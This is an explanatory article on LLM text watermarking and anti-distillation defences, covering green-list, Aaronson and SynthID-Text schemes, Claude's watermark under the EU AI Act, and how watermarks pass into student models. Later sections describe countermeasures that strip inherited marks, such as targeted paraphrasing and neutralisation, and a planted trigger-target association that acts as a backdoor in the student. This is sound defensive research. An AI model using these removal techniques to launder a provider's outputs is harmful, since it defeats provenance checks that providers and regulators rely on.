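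Perturbation could add more protection against distillers who buy conversation logs from legitimate customers, a practice that Tom's Hardware describes as hard to stop. These logs come from normal work on normal accounts, so classifiers have nothing suspicious to detect and the provider has no reason to ban anyone. A perturbation stays in the text when the log is sold. However, the provider can't know which conversations customers will sell, so it would have to alter everyone's, and the buyer could still clean the text before training.

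The case for perturbation is strongest when an API shows full reasoning traces, because a distiller can collect the reasoning without any attack and there is far more text to perturb. But trace rewriting, the text method that most impaired distillation, still protected slightly less well than withholding the traces, so a provider would choose it over withholding only if its customers wanted traces to read.

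Rewriting traces wouldn't suit customers who supervise agents the way O'Shei describes, because they need to see what the model actually wrote. If the developer has published the model's weights, a distiller can run the model on its own machines and collect unaltered traces.

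## How does a text watermark work?

Text watermarks differ in how the secret key influences a model's choice of words. The best-known early scheme raises the probability of some words. The schemes behind Gemini's and Claude's watermarks preserve the model's probabilities on average and change only how the software samples words from them.

### A secret list of favoured tokens

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed dividing the vocabulary into a "green" list of favoured tokens and a "red" list of all the others. The lists change at every position. To write each token, the software takes these steps:

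1. Feed the secret key and the preceding token into a hash function. The resulting number looks random but is always the same for the same inputs.
2. Use that number to shuffle the vocabulary, and put a fixed share $\gamma$ of it, such as half, on the green list.
3. Add a small bonus $\delta$ to the logit of every green token.
4. Convert the logits to probabilities and sample as usual.

Suppose a model has written "The weather today was cold and", and gives "grey" and "overcast" a 50% chance each. If only "grey" is green and the bonus is 2, the probability of "grey" rises to 88%. After a different token, "overcast" might be the green word, so a reader wouldn't notice a constant preference for either.

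The bonus has much less effect when one token is far more likely than the rest. After "2 + 2 =", a model might give "4" a probability of 99.9%. Even if "4" is red and half of the remaining 0.1% is green, "4" keeps 99.6%. But the chance of a wrong token rises fourfold, from 0.1% to 0.4%. A larger bonus makes the watermark easier to detect but also makes unsuitable words more likely.

### Counting the green tokens

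The detector needs only the text and the key. It can rebuild each green list from the key and the preceding token, without the prompt or the model. It then counts the green tokens. If $X$ of the $N$ tokens are green, the general formula in Goldwasser's *Watermarking Notes* is

$$z = \frac{X - \gamma N}{\sqrt{N\gamma(1-\gamma)}} .$$

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the count in unmarked text. With half the vocabulary green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. If the detector finds 130, then

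$$z = \frac{130-100}{\sqrt{200 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}} = \frac{30}{7.07} \approx 4.2 .$$

The p-value is about 1 in 90,000, meaning that an unmarked text would reach a count this high about once in 90,000 tests.

Longer texts give much stronger evidence. If 60% of the tokens are green, $z$ is 2.8 for 200 tokens, and a score that high occurs by chance about once in 430 tests. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* works through the same example with 1,000 tokens, where $z$ is 6.3. A score that high occurs by chance about once in 10 billion tests.

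These figures assume that each token is independent evidence. A repeated phrase reuses the same green lists, so a well-designed detector counts each distinct pair of consecutive tokens only once.

### Changing only the source of randomness

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed another approach while on leave at OpenAI and described it in a November 2022 talk, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. Aaronson's scheme replaces the random numbers used in sampling with numbers computed from a secret key and the last few tokens. Someone without the key can't tell these numbers from truly random ones.

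For each candidate token $i$, the key produces a number $r_i$ between 0 and 1. If the model gives the token a probability of $p_i$, the software picks the token with the largest value of $r_i^{1/p_i}$. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Token | Model's probability $p_i$ | Number from the key $r_i$ | $r_i^{1/p_i}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| overcast | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
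| gloomy | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.03 |

Here the software writes "overcast", although "grey" is more probable. Over many keys or contexts, it would pick "grey" 50% of the time, "overcast" 30% and "gloomy" 20%, just as ordinary sampling would.

To test a text, the detector recomputes the number that belongs to each token. *MirrorMark* (2026) explains that these numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in unmarked text but tend to be high in marked text. The formula implies that the number for a token the model chose with probability $p$ averages $1/(1+p)$. For a token with a 30% probability, that is 0.77, compared with 0.5 in unmarked text. For a token that was certain, the average is also 0.5, so it adds no evidence.

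Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a prototype, and a few hundred tokens seemed enough for a reasonable signal. OpenAI's leadership decided not to deploy it, mostly because they feared customers would leave for a competitor without a watermark, according to Aaronson's *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*. In an OpenAI survey, almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*.

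### A tournament between candidate tokens

Google DeepMind developed a related method, SynthID-Text, and uses it in Gemini. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe how it picks each token through a knockout tournament with $m$ rounds:

1. Hash the secret key and the last four tokens to get a seed.
2. Use the seed to give every token in the vocabulary $m$ bits (zeros or ones), one for each round.
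3. Draw $2^m$ candidates from the model's probabilities, allowing repeats.
4. Pair the candidates at random and compare their first bits. A token with a 1 beats a token with a 0, and the software breaks ties at random.
5. Pair the winners and compare their second bits. Continue until one candidate remains, and write that token.

Raschka's *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* gives a small example with three rounds and therefore eight candidates. The first three columns of the table are his, and the others show each word's probability after each round.

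| Word | Model's probability | Bits | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 50% | 1, 0, 1 | 72.5% | 62.7% | 82.4% |
| overcast | 30% | 0, 1, 0 | 13.5% | 25.2% | 7.9% |
| gloomy | 15% | 0, 0, 1 | 6.8% | 5.8% | 7.7% |
| cloudy | 5% | 1, 0, 0 | 7.3% | 6.3% | 2.0% |

In Raschka's draw, the first-round pairs are cloudy–grey, overcast–grey, gloomy–overcast and grey–grey. "Grey" beats "overcast" because its first bit is 1. The other three pairs tie, and "cloudy", "overcast" and "grey" advance at random. In the second round, "grey" advances from a tie with "cloudy", and "overcast" beats the other "grey". In the final, "grey" has a 1 and "overcast" has a 0, so the model writes "grey".

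The percentages follow from a formula in *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026). If $g(w)$ is the bit of word $w$ in a round, and $r$ is the total probability of the words whose bit is 1, the round changes the word's probability from $p(w)$ to

$$p'(w) = p(w)\,\big(1 + g(w) - r\big).$$

In the first round, "grey" and "cloudy" have a 1, so $r$ is 0.55 and the probability of "grey" becomes $0.5 \times 1.45$, or 72.5%. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Without the formula, a tournament that long would require drawing more than a billion candidates for every token. With it, the software can compute the final probabilities directly and draw once. On a 7-billion-parameter model, this added 0.57% to the time per token.

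The simplest detector recomputes the bits of every token in the text and averages them. About half the bits should be ones in unmarked text, and more than half in marked text. For example, 200 tokens with 30 rounds each give 6,000 bits. If 52% of them are ones, $z$ is 3.1 and the p-value is about 1 in 1,000. Later rounds add less evidence than earlier ones because each round uses up some of the randomness in the choice of token.

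Dathathri and colleagues found SynthID-Text easier to detect than Aaronson's scheme in texts of the same length, especially at low temperatures. Their main experiments used a detector trained on examples of marked and unmarked text. *TextSeal* (2026) argues against using trained detectors where a false positive could lead to a wrongful accusation. A trained detector's error rate depends on how closely new texts resemble its training examples, while a test based on p-values has a stated false-positive rate as long as its statistical assumptions hold.

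### What "distortion-free" promises

Aaronson's scheme and the two-candidate tournament are often called distortion-free, or non-distortionary. The weakest version of this property concerns a single token. For every token $v$, its probability averaged over all possible seeds $r_t$ must equal the model's own:

$$\mathbb{E}_{r_t}\big[P_{\text{wm}}(v \mid x_{<t}, r_t)\big] = p(v \mid x_{<t})$$

This follows from the tournament formula. Each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so $g(w)$ and $r$ both average one half and cancel, leaving $p(w)$. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates the theorem that extends this result to any number of rounds.

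The green-list scheme doesn't have this property. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 90% and another 10%, each word is green half the time, and the bonus is 2. Averaged over the four possible cases, the first word's probability falls to about 83%. The model therefore writes its less likely words more often, as it would at a higher temperature.

A stronger version covers a whole answer. For every prompt $x$ and every complete answer $y$, the probability averaged over keys $k$ must be unchanged:

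$$\mathbb{E}_{k}\big[P_k(y \mid x)\big] = p(y \mid x)$$

This fails if the same four tokens occur twice in an answer, because they produce the same seed and favour the same next words. Repeated phrases could then make the model repeat itself in a loop. SynthID-Text avoids this by keeping a record of the contexts it has used and sampling normally when one recurs. Answers then follow the same distribution as unmarked ones, so their average quality is the same.

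The guarantee for one answer doesn't extend to many answers to the same prompt. Suppose a model can reply with either of two equally likely words. Under Aaronson's scheme, each word still appears half the time when averaged over keys, so the guarantee holds for one answer. But with the same key and context, the model gives the same word every time, whereas two unmarked answers would differ half the time.

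The tournament reduces variety less because its outcome is still partly random. With the bits in Raschka's example, 1,000 answers to the same prompt would use "grey" about 824 times instead of 500. This doesn't matter to a customer who asks for one answer, but 20 slogans requested separately may be more similar to each other.

The software can reduce this effect by storing the contexts from its last $K$ answers as well. The guarantee then covers $K$ answers together, but more tokens go unmarked, which makes detection harder. Dathathri and colleagues mostly applied the guarantee to one answer at a time and accepted some loss of variety. A provider that keeps the same key repeats the same small preferences over millions of answers, so a student model might learn them.

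### Did the quality change?

Before using SynthID-Text in Gemini, Google tested it on live traffic by sending a random share of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without a watermark. Users could rate responses with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Over about 20 million responses, the watermarked model's share of thumbs-up ratings was 0.01% higher and its share of thumbs-down ratings was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

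Random assignment makes this a strong test for a noticeable drop in quality, but a poor one for reduced variety, because most users rate one response without seeing the others the model could have written.

In a smaller test, people compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions from ELI5, a collection of questions that call for simple explanations. The answers came from Gemma 7B, a smaller Google model. The raters had no significant preference on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. Standard benchmarks and perplexity showed no significant difference either.

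Google's own researchers ran these tests, though they published the data from the smaller test. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) reports no effect on content, creativity or readability in internal testing, but gives no figures. OpenAI reports little or no change in benchmark scores from textGrain, the watermark it announced in October 2026. No independent team seems to have published a comparable test of a watermark in one of these products.

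The writer John Gruber doubted that a detectable signal could be added to the choice of words without affecting the meaning. Aaronson replied that the model was already choosing at random among a vast number of roughly equally good texts. Marked text does differ from what the model would otherwise have written, but there is no reason for it to be worse under a distortion-free scheme. Gruber's concern applies better to green lists, which change the model's probabilities.

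### Why exact text carries little of the mark

A watermark can only work where the model has more than one plausible next word. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only correct continuation is "Mathematica", so every candidate in the tournament is likely to be the same word and the bits can't change which word wins.

A short calculation shows how quickly the evidence disappears. In the first round of the tournament, the average probability that the winner has a 1 is

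$$\frac12 + \frac14\Big(1 - \sum_w p(w)^2\Big).$$

If two words are equally likely, this is 62.5%, well above the 50% of unmarked text. If one word has a 99% chance and another has 1%, it is 50.5%. A detector that used only the first round would need about 256 tokens to reach a $z$ of 4 in the first case, but about 163,000 in the second. More rounds help in both cases, but they have no effect when only one word is possible.

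In OpenAI's tests of textGrain, detection depended on the length and subject of the text. A detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked passages found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages on subjects such as psychology. Detection rates were much lower for mathematics, according to Search Engine Journal.

Proofreading leaves even less to detect, because the watermark can affect only the words the model changes. But a translation can carry a full watermark, since the model chooses every word.

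How well a watermark works in code is less clear. Anthropic expects code to carry less of the mark than most other text because one wrong symbol can break a program, though comments leave more freedom. Aaronson thinks most code offers plenty of choice, for example in variable names, spacing and whether to write `a+b` or `b+a`. But these choices help only when the model is uncertain which to make. If it almost always names a counter `i`, the other valid names don't help. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger models and models trained on human feedback tend to be more certain, so the signal may get weaker as models improve.

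### Claude's watermark and the EU marking duty

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic said future Claude models would watermark their text using a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic has not published the exact settings (Every, *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained*, 2026).

Anthropic introduced the watermark to comply with Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the article has required providers to mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect, though systems released before that date had until 2 December. Anthropic is one of around 190 organisations that signed a voluntary code of practice, which sets out a way to comply. The code doesn't require a watermark in free-form text shorter than 200 tokens.

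Anthropic's watermark applies worldwide because the company doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it by region. It covers Claude's apps, the API and the cloud companies that resell access, so a distiller's API queries also return marked text. OpenAI, by contrast, turns textGrain on by default for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU but leaves it off for API customers unless they ask for it, according to New University's *New AI watermarks blur the line on who wrote what* (2026). Most text a distiller collects through OpenAI's API is therefore unlikely to be marked.

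Anthropic has since added the watermark to older models. However, its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that text from six of them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, may not reliably carry the mark if a developer changes the temperature or two related sampling settings. A distiller could also change these settings.

According to Anthropic, neither the watermark nor its key identifies a user, organisation or conversation. A positive test suggests only that Claude was probably involved in producing the text, perhaps just as an editor or translator.

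### Who can use the detector

In August, Anthropic said it would soon offer a watermark detection API, and Aaronson understood this to mean that anyone could check a text. But in early December, the detector was in private preview, open only to eligible organisations such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers, educational organisations and independent researchers. Some companies that must check their own Claude outputs under the AI Act could also use it. Anthropic plans to widen access but hasn't given a date.

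OpenAI also limits its detector to approved researchers and expert organisations. The company says this is partly because of the method's limitations, such as its weakness on short texts and mathematics, according to Business Today's *OpenAI plans to watermark ChatGPT and Codex text output in EU*.

Anthropic presents the watermark as a transparency measure for people who want to know whether AI helped to produce a text, not as a way to detect distillation. The detector could in principle recognise Claude's text in a distiller's training set, but distillers rarely publish that data. A provider can usually examine only the finished student model, and the detector was designed for text that Claude produced, not for the student's output.

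## Does the watermark pass into a student, and can it be removed?

A student trained on watermarked text learns some of the word preferences that the secret key gave the teacher. This trace, known as radioactivity, is much fainter than the mark in the teacher's text, but a provider can detect it by testing enough of the student's output. Distillers can weaken or remove the trace that common watermarks leave, so researchers have designed marks that students learn more readily.

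### Earlier ways to mark a student

Researchers first marked students through classifiers' answers. In 2019, Szyller and colleagues introduced DAWN, which returns wrong labels for a small, secret selection of inputs, fewer than 1 in 200. A student trained on these labels tends to memorise them, so the provider can send the same inputs to a suspected copy and count how many of the wrong labels come back. A distiller might erase these memorised errors, a risk that Jia and colleagues addressed in 2021 with entangled watermarks. Their method makes the teacher recognise marked inputs by the same internal features it uses for ordinary ones, so removing the mark from a copy also lowers the copy's accuracy.

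Xuanli He and colleagues adapted the idea to text in 2022 by replacing some words with chosen synonyms. Their follow-up, CATER, chooses each replacement based on the grammatical context. This keeps the overall frequency of each word almost unchanged and makes the pattern harder to spot.

Synonym marks are prone to false alarms. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* tests the earlier synonym method with 20 queries per check. In repeated trials on three student models, the method flagged the marked versions every time, but it also flagged the same models in 99 to 100% of trials when they had not trained on the teacher's text. A fixed list of synonyms can easily coincide with words that models prefer anyway, and Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, report that this makes the p-values of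 both synonym methods unreliable. Green lists largely avoid this problem because they change with the context and depend on a key, so a model's ordinary preferences should average out.

### What a student inherits

If "grey" is on the green list after "and", the teacher writes "and grey" more often than it otherwise would. A student trained on hundreds of such examples gives "grey" a higher probability after "and". Because the key gives each context an unrelated green list, the student learns nothing about the lists for contexts missing from its training data. The inherited watermark therefore consists of many small, separate changes in word probabilities.

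For this reason, the ordinary detector works poorly on arbitrary text from the student. Most of that text contains contexts in which the student never learned a preference. Sander and colleagues instead recreate the contexts in which the teacher wrote marked text. How well this works depends on whether the provider can run the student or only read its replies, and on whether the provider has kept the text that the distiller collected.

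If the provider can run the student, it feeds marked text from the teacher through the student and checks at each position whether the student's predicted next token is green. If it can only query the student through an API, it sends prompts and scores the replies, counting only positions where the preceding tokens also occur in marked text from the teacher. In one test with 75,000 scored tokens, this filter lowered the p-value from about $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-12}$.

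A provider that doesn't know which text the distiller used can generate new marked text of a similar kind, such as English dialogues. Many of the same short word sequences will occur in the new text and the distiller's text.

In their main experiment, Sander and colleagues had Llama-2-chat-7B write 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens. They then fine-tuned Llama-1-7B on mixtures of marked and unmarked text. The table shows the p-values and how much of the training data was marked.

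| | Provider can run the student | Provider sees only the student's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Provider has the distiller's training text | Below $10^{-30}$ with 1% marked | Below $10^{-10}$ with 1% marked |
| Provider doesn't have it | Below $10^{-5}$ with 5% marked | Below $10^{-5}$ with about 10% marked |

A provider that suspects certain accounts falls between the two rows, because its logs contain some of the distiller's text and much unrelated text. With access to the student and 5% of its training data watermarked, Sander and colleagues reached a p-value below $10^{-30}$ when a tenth of the logged text had been used to train the student, and about $10^{-6}$ when only a thousandth had. Careful account tracking can therefore make the watermark test much stronger, even if the provider can't identify exactly which requests came from the distiller.

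### Why repeated contexts spoil the p-value

Sander and colleagues count each combination of context and next token only once, as a detector for ordinary text should, because a student that writes "and grey" 500 times is repeating a single habit.

Testing a student requires a second precaution. The provider's prompts often contain marked text, and a model tends to repeat phrases from its prompt, so even a student that never trained on marked text would appear to carry the mark. To prevent this, Sander and colleagues skip any context that already appeared in the prompt, or earlier in the text they feed through the student.

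They checked both rules on students trained only on unmarked text, whose p-values should average 0.5. With both rules, the average was 0.42 for replies and 0.46 for students they could run. When they removed repeated combinations but still allowed contexts from the prompt, the average for replies fell below $10^{-30}$. A provider that made this mistake would seem to have near-certain evidence against innocent developers.

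### How many tokens does the test need?

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a student picks green tokens 51% of the time instead of 50%. Over $N$ scored tokens, the expected excess is $0.01N$, and the standard deviation of the count is $0.5\sqrt{N}$, so

$$z = \frac{0.01N}{0.5\sqrt{N}} = 0.02\sqrt{N}.$$

A p-value of $10^{-5}$ requires a $z$ of about 4.26, which gives an $N$ of about 45,000 tokens. At that sample size, the student would cross the threshold only about half the time, because the actual count varies around its expected value. The provider would need about 77,000 tokens to detect the watermark 90% of the time.

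The number of tokens the provider needs grows with the inverse square of the excess. If the student picks green tokens 50.5% of the time, the provider needs four times as many, or about 180,000.

The same calculation shows why filtering helps. Suppose the student picks green tokens 60% of the time in a tenth of all contexts and 50% in the rest, which averages 51%. If the provider scores every token, it needs about 45,000 tokens to detect the watermark. If it scores only the contexts where the student learned something, it needs about 450, which it can find in about 4,500 tokens of replies. In practice, a provider can only guess which contexts these are.

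Sander and colleagues scored 600,000 tokens for each test through an API, after filtering about 1.5 million tokens of replies. That takes on the order of 10,000 queries, so the student's developer might notice the test or limit the account.

### What makes the trace stronger or weaker

The trace grows stronger the more closely a student fits its training data. With fully marked data and 10,000 scored predictions, one pass over the data gave a p-value of about $10^{-21}$, and four passes gave about $10^{-35}$. Raising the learning rate tenfold lowered the p-value from $10^{-32}$ to $10^{-58}$. Training only small add-on matrices left a weaker trace, with a p-value of $10^{-11}$. The trace was about as strong in a 13-billion-parameter student as in a 7-billion-parameter one.

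How strongly the watermark shows up in a student also depends on the kind of text tested. When Sander and colleagues trained a student on watermarked English text and tested it in four other languages, the p-values ranged from about $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-2}$, compared with less than $10^{-50}$ in English. A provider that doesn't know what the distiller copied can test several kinds of text and combine the p-values with Fisher's method.

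The number of preceding tokens the key uses has an especially large effect on whether the watermark passes into the student. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 100,000 possible one-token contexts and $10^{20}$ possible four-token contexts. Most four-token contexts never recur in a training set, so the student can't learn which tokens the watermark favors after them. In tests on 30,000 tokens of replies, the average p-value for a green-list mark rose from about $10^{-44}$ with one preceding token to $10^{-10}$ with two and 0.04 with four.

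Training on watermarked text didn't seem to harm the student. Its average score on four benchmarks was 15.7% when all the training data was watermarked and 15.8% when none was. But the student also scored 15.7% before fine-tuning, so these benchmarks would hardly show a difference in what it learned.

### Do SynthID-type marks pass on as strongly as green lists?

A distortion-free watermark can leave a trace in a student if the provider keeps using the same key. Sander and colleagues found that Aaronson's distortion-free scheme passed into students at least as strongly as green lists did. With two preceding tokens, the p-values averaged about $10^{-18}$ for Aaronson's scheme and $10^{-10}$ for green lists. *TextSeal*, which presents a variant of Aaronson's scheme that alternates between two keys, also reports that its mark passes into students.

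Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, compared green lists with SynthID-Text. They trained a student, Llama-7b, on 200,000 questions and answers from the teacher GLM-4-9b-chat, then had it continue ordinary web text. The table gives the median p-values over samples of one million tokens.

| Preceding tokens used by the key | Green list | SynthID-Text |
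|---|---|---|
| None (the same preferences everywhere) | About $10^{-25978}$ | About $10^{-4027}$ |
| 1 | About $10^{-2536}$ | About $10^{-886}$ |
| 2 | About $10^{-23}$ | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.64 |

SynthID-Text left a weaker trace in every row where the test found one. Because the exponent grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, a provider would need about three times as many tokens for equally strong evidence from SynthID-Text with one preceding token, and about six times as many with none.

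With two preceding tokens, whether the SynthID-Text watermark passes to the student depends on the student model. The smaller and newer Llama-3.2-1b did inherit it, with a p-value of about $10^{-32}$, though its green-list trace was again stronger, at $10^{-87}$.

The test may also have missed a faint trace of the watermark in Llama-7b. A student trained on unmarked text should have a median p-value near 0.5, but in this SynthID-Text test it was 0.99. The student's natural wording probably scored lower than chance under this key, which would have hidden part of any inherited mark. With another key, its wording could score higher than chance and cause false alarms.

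These results suggest that the watermarks in current products pass into students only faintly. Dathathri and colleagues describe SynthID-Text as using the four preceding tokens as context, one more than the longest context Pan and colleagues tested. Pan and colleagues also used a stronger version of SynthID-Text that marks repeated contexts, whereas the version that preserves the distribution of whole answers skips them. Anthropic hasn't published Claude's settings, so its watermark could pass into students more or less strongly.

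The size of a real campaign might partly make up for this. Pan and colleagues found that students inherited the mark most strongly for contexts that appeared often in the training data. A distiller who collects millions of exchanges instead of 200,000 gives the student many more repetitions of each common phrase. None of these studies trained a student on that much marked text.

### Removing the trace

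Distillers may weaken the trace without trying to. Sander and colleagues trained a student on data in which 10% of the text was watermarked, then trained it further on human-written conversations. The further training raised the detection test's p-value from about $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-8}$, but the provider could still detect the trace.

Pan and colleagues tested three deliberate countermeasures, none of which requires access to the provider's detector or key:

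- **General paraphrasing** rewrites the training data without considering the watermark.
- **Targeted paraphrasing** also steers the rewriting away from the preferences that the watermark seems to favour.
- **Neutralisation** leaves the training data alone and offsets those preferences when the finished student writes.

Both watermarks were tested with zero, one and two preceding tokens. The table shows median p-values for the Llama-7b student, using only the largest sample for each watermark. It leaves out SynthID-Text with two preceding tokens, which the test didn't detect even without a countermeasure.

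| Watermark | Preceding tokens | Tokens scored | No countermeasure | General paraphrasing | Targeted paraphrasing | Neutralisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | None | 3,000 | $3\times10^{-81}$ | $1\times10^{-5}$ | 0.80 | 0.012 |
| Green list | 1 | 30,000 | $8\times10^{-79}$ | $1\times10^{-7}$ | 0.74 | 0.012 |
| Green list | 2 | 1,000,000 | $2\times10^{-23}$ | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
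| SynthID-Text | None | 3,000 | $1\times10^{-13}$ | 0.81 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| SynthID-Text | 1 | 30,000 | $2\times10^{-28}$ | 0.015 | 0.45 | 0.044 |

Targeted paraphrasing removed every detectable trace. General paraphrasing removed the weaker marks but left clear evidence of the two strongest. Pan and colleagues also tried neutralisation on two green-list variants designed to withstand editing, and it removed the trace of both.

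They describe neutralisation as complete, but two of their results cast doubt on that. For the green list with no preceding tokens, the p-value after neutralisation fell from 0.08 to 0.03 to 0.012 as the sample grew from 1,000 to 3,000 tokens. If that trend continued, it would reach $10^{-5}$ at about 10,000 tokens. For the green list with one preceding token, it would take about 110,000 tokens, still well below the 600,000 that Sander and colleagues scored. The Llama-3.2-1b student showed no such trend with either green-list mark.

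### What removal costs the student

The countermeasures differed much more in how much of the teacher's ability they preserved. The table gives MT-Bench scores (on a scale of 1 to 10), averaged over the six watermark settings.

| Student | Before distillation | After distillation | General paraphrasing | Targeted paraphrasing | Neutralisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7b | 2.64 | 4.10 | 3.16 | 2.71 | 4.02 |
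| Llama-3.2-1b | 2.78 | 3.01 | 1.43 | 1.24 | 2.99 |

With neutralisation, Llama-7b kept about 94% of its gains from distillation, compared with about a third under general paraphrasing and almost none under targeted paraphrasing. Both kinds of paraphrasing left the smaller student much worse than before distillation. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, neutralisation never lowered a score by more than 3%, while targeted paraphrasing lowered some scores by about 20%.

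Pan and colleagues paraphrased with DIPPER, an older tool. Ngo and Chattopadhyay could not repair style-steered traces with DIPPER but succeeded with a 14-billion-parameter language model. A similar model might remove the watermark while preserving more of the content.

Neutralisation also took the least preparation, 3.6 hours on eight GPUs compared with more than 30 hours for either kind of paraphrasing. Pan and colleagues say it works because the watermark depends only on the last token or two, while knowledge depends on the whole passage. A distiller can therefore offset the watermark without much effect on the knowledge the student learns.

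However, neutralisation, unlike paraphrasing, corrects only the student's output and leaves the inherited watermark in its weights. If the distiller publishes the weights, the provider can run the student without the correction and test it for the watermark. Neutralisation therefore mainly protects distillers who offer their student only through an API.

### Combining several teachers

A distiller can also weaken the trace by training on answers from several teachers. Pan and colleagues combined 100,000 answers from a teacher with a green-list mark and 100,000 from a teacher with SynthID-Text. The detection p-values rose from about $10^{-28}$ to about $10^{-8}$ for the green list and from $10^{-10}$ to 0.003 for SynthID-Text.

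The green-list result is about what dilution alone would produce, since halving a teacher's share of the data roughly halves $z$, from about 11 to 5.7. The provider can offset this by scoring four times as many tokens. With ten equal teachers, it would need about a hundred times as many. In a test with several green-list teachers and randomly chosen keys, detection got harder as the number of teachers grew, while the student's MT-Bench score stayed about the same.

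Two watermarks can also cancel each other out. When Pan and colleagues gave two teachers exactly opposite green lists, neither watermark was detectable in the student (p = 0.28 and 0.72). Companies that choose their keys independently would almost never end up with opposite lists. But a distiller may want several teachers anyway, so diluting the watermarks takes no special effort.

### A green list fitted to what students learn

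An ordinary green list treats all green tokens alike, including obscure ones that a student will hardly ever write. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* uses a proxy student to choose the tokens that would do most to teach a student the green list. It starts from the same calculation as antidistillation sampling but replaces the downstream loss with the proxy's total probability of writing a green token:

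$$L = \sum_{v \in S} p_P(v)$$

Here $S$ is the green list for the current context and $p_P(v)$ is the proxy's probability for token $v$. The provider wants to favour tokens that would raise $L$ if the proxy trained on them. This effect is again an inner product of two gradients, but $L$ changes with every context, so computing it exactly would take too long. The method assumes that training can move each of the proxy's logits equally easily and independently of the others. This holds exactly when only the proxy's last layer trains. The inner product then simplifies, apart from constants that don't affect sampling, to

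$$\Delta(v) = p_P(v)\,\big(\mathbf{1}[v \in S] - L\big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[v \in S]$ is 1 for green tokens and 0 for the rest. The provider multiplies this by a strength $\lambda$ and adds it to the teacher's log-probabilities. Each token takes one extra pass through the proxy.

The formula makes the largest changes where the proxy splits its probability between likely tokens. Suppose the proxy gives "grey" 50%, "overcast" 30%, "gloomy" 15% and "cloudy" 5%, and that "grey" and "gloomy" are green. Then $L$ is 0.65, and the formula changes the four tokens by 0.175, −0.195, 0.053 and −0.033. "Grey" gains more than "gloomy" because a student is more likely to generate it.

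The fitted method changes almost nothing where the answer is nearly certain. Suppose both models give "4" a probability of 99.9% after "2 + 2 =", "4" is not green, and half of the remaining probability is on green tokens. An ordinary green-list bonus of 5 would raise the chance of a wrong token from 0.1% to about 7%, while the fitted method at $\lambda = 64$ would raise it to at most 0.11%. In the experiments, the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K was about the same at these two strengths, around 80%.

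### How reliably the fitted mark works

To test a student, the provider measures $g$, the average probability that it writes a green token after $n$ different contexts. With a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary on the green list, a cautious upper limit for the p-value is

$$p = e^{-2n(g-\gamma)^2}.$$

For a student that picks green tokens 51% of the time, this requires about 58,000 contexts to reach $10^{-5}$, compared with 45,000 under the usual approximation.

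The experiments used 100 students trained on marked GSM8K answers and 100 trained on unmarked ones. In the most realistic case, the provider saw only the student's text, didn't have the student's training data and had used a proxy from another model family. At a threshold that flagged none of the unmarked students, the fitted mark identified 55% of the marked students and the ordinary green list identified 24%. Because only 100 unmarked students were tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%.

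The mark greatly reduced the teacher's accuracy. At this strength, the teacher solved 67% of GSM8K problems, while Ma, Yeoh and colleagues measured 88.8% for the same model without a defence. A distortion-free watermark avoids this loss, though it leaves less to detect in arithmetic. The paper suggests that providers would apply the fitted mark only to requests they suspect. The student's training data would then be partly unmarked, and both methods weakened as the marked share fell.

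The fitted mark also had a better trade-off than the green list in dialogue and programming. The same was true when training updated all the student's parameters or used low precision. None of these experiments trained a marked student further on other data, so they don't show how long the mark would last.

### A phrase planted in the reasoning

The trace-rewriting method can plant a much more conspicuous mark. A second model inserts a secret association of the form "trigger = target" into 10% of the teacher's traces, and a student that trains on them learns it. The provider later asks the student questions containing the trigger and checks whether it responds with the target.

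The table compares this with an ordinary green list on GSM8K. Each cell gives the detection rate with 5 queries and then with 20.

| Student | Planted phrase | Green list |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55%, 99% | 0%, 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98%, 100% | 39%, 88% |

The false-alarm rate for the planted phrase was zero except for Llama-3.1-8B with 20 queries, where it was 2%. The teacher's accuracy rose from 88.8% to 91.0%, presumably because the larger second model again corrected some mistakes. With the green list, accuracy fell to 71.2%.

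The planted phrase needs so few queries because an unrelated model is very unlikely to produce a strange target. A green list only changes how often ordinary words appear, and 20 answers to arithmetic problems contain far too few tokens to detect that change. The comparison therefore understates how well a green list can work when a provider sends thousands of queries.

The false-alarm rates also come from only three student models. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues ran 100 trials on each, changing the prompts rather than training new models. The results show that the test rarely misfires on those three models, but not how often it would flag other companies' models.

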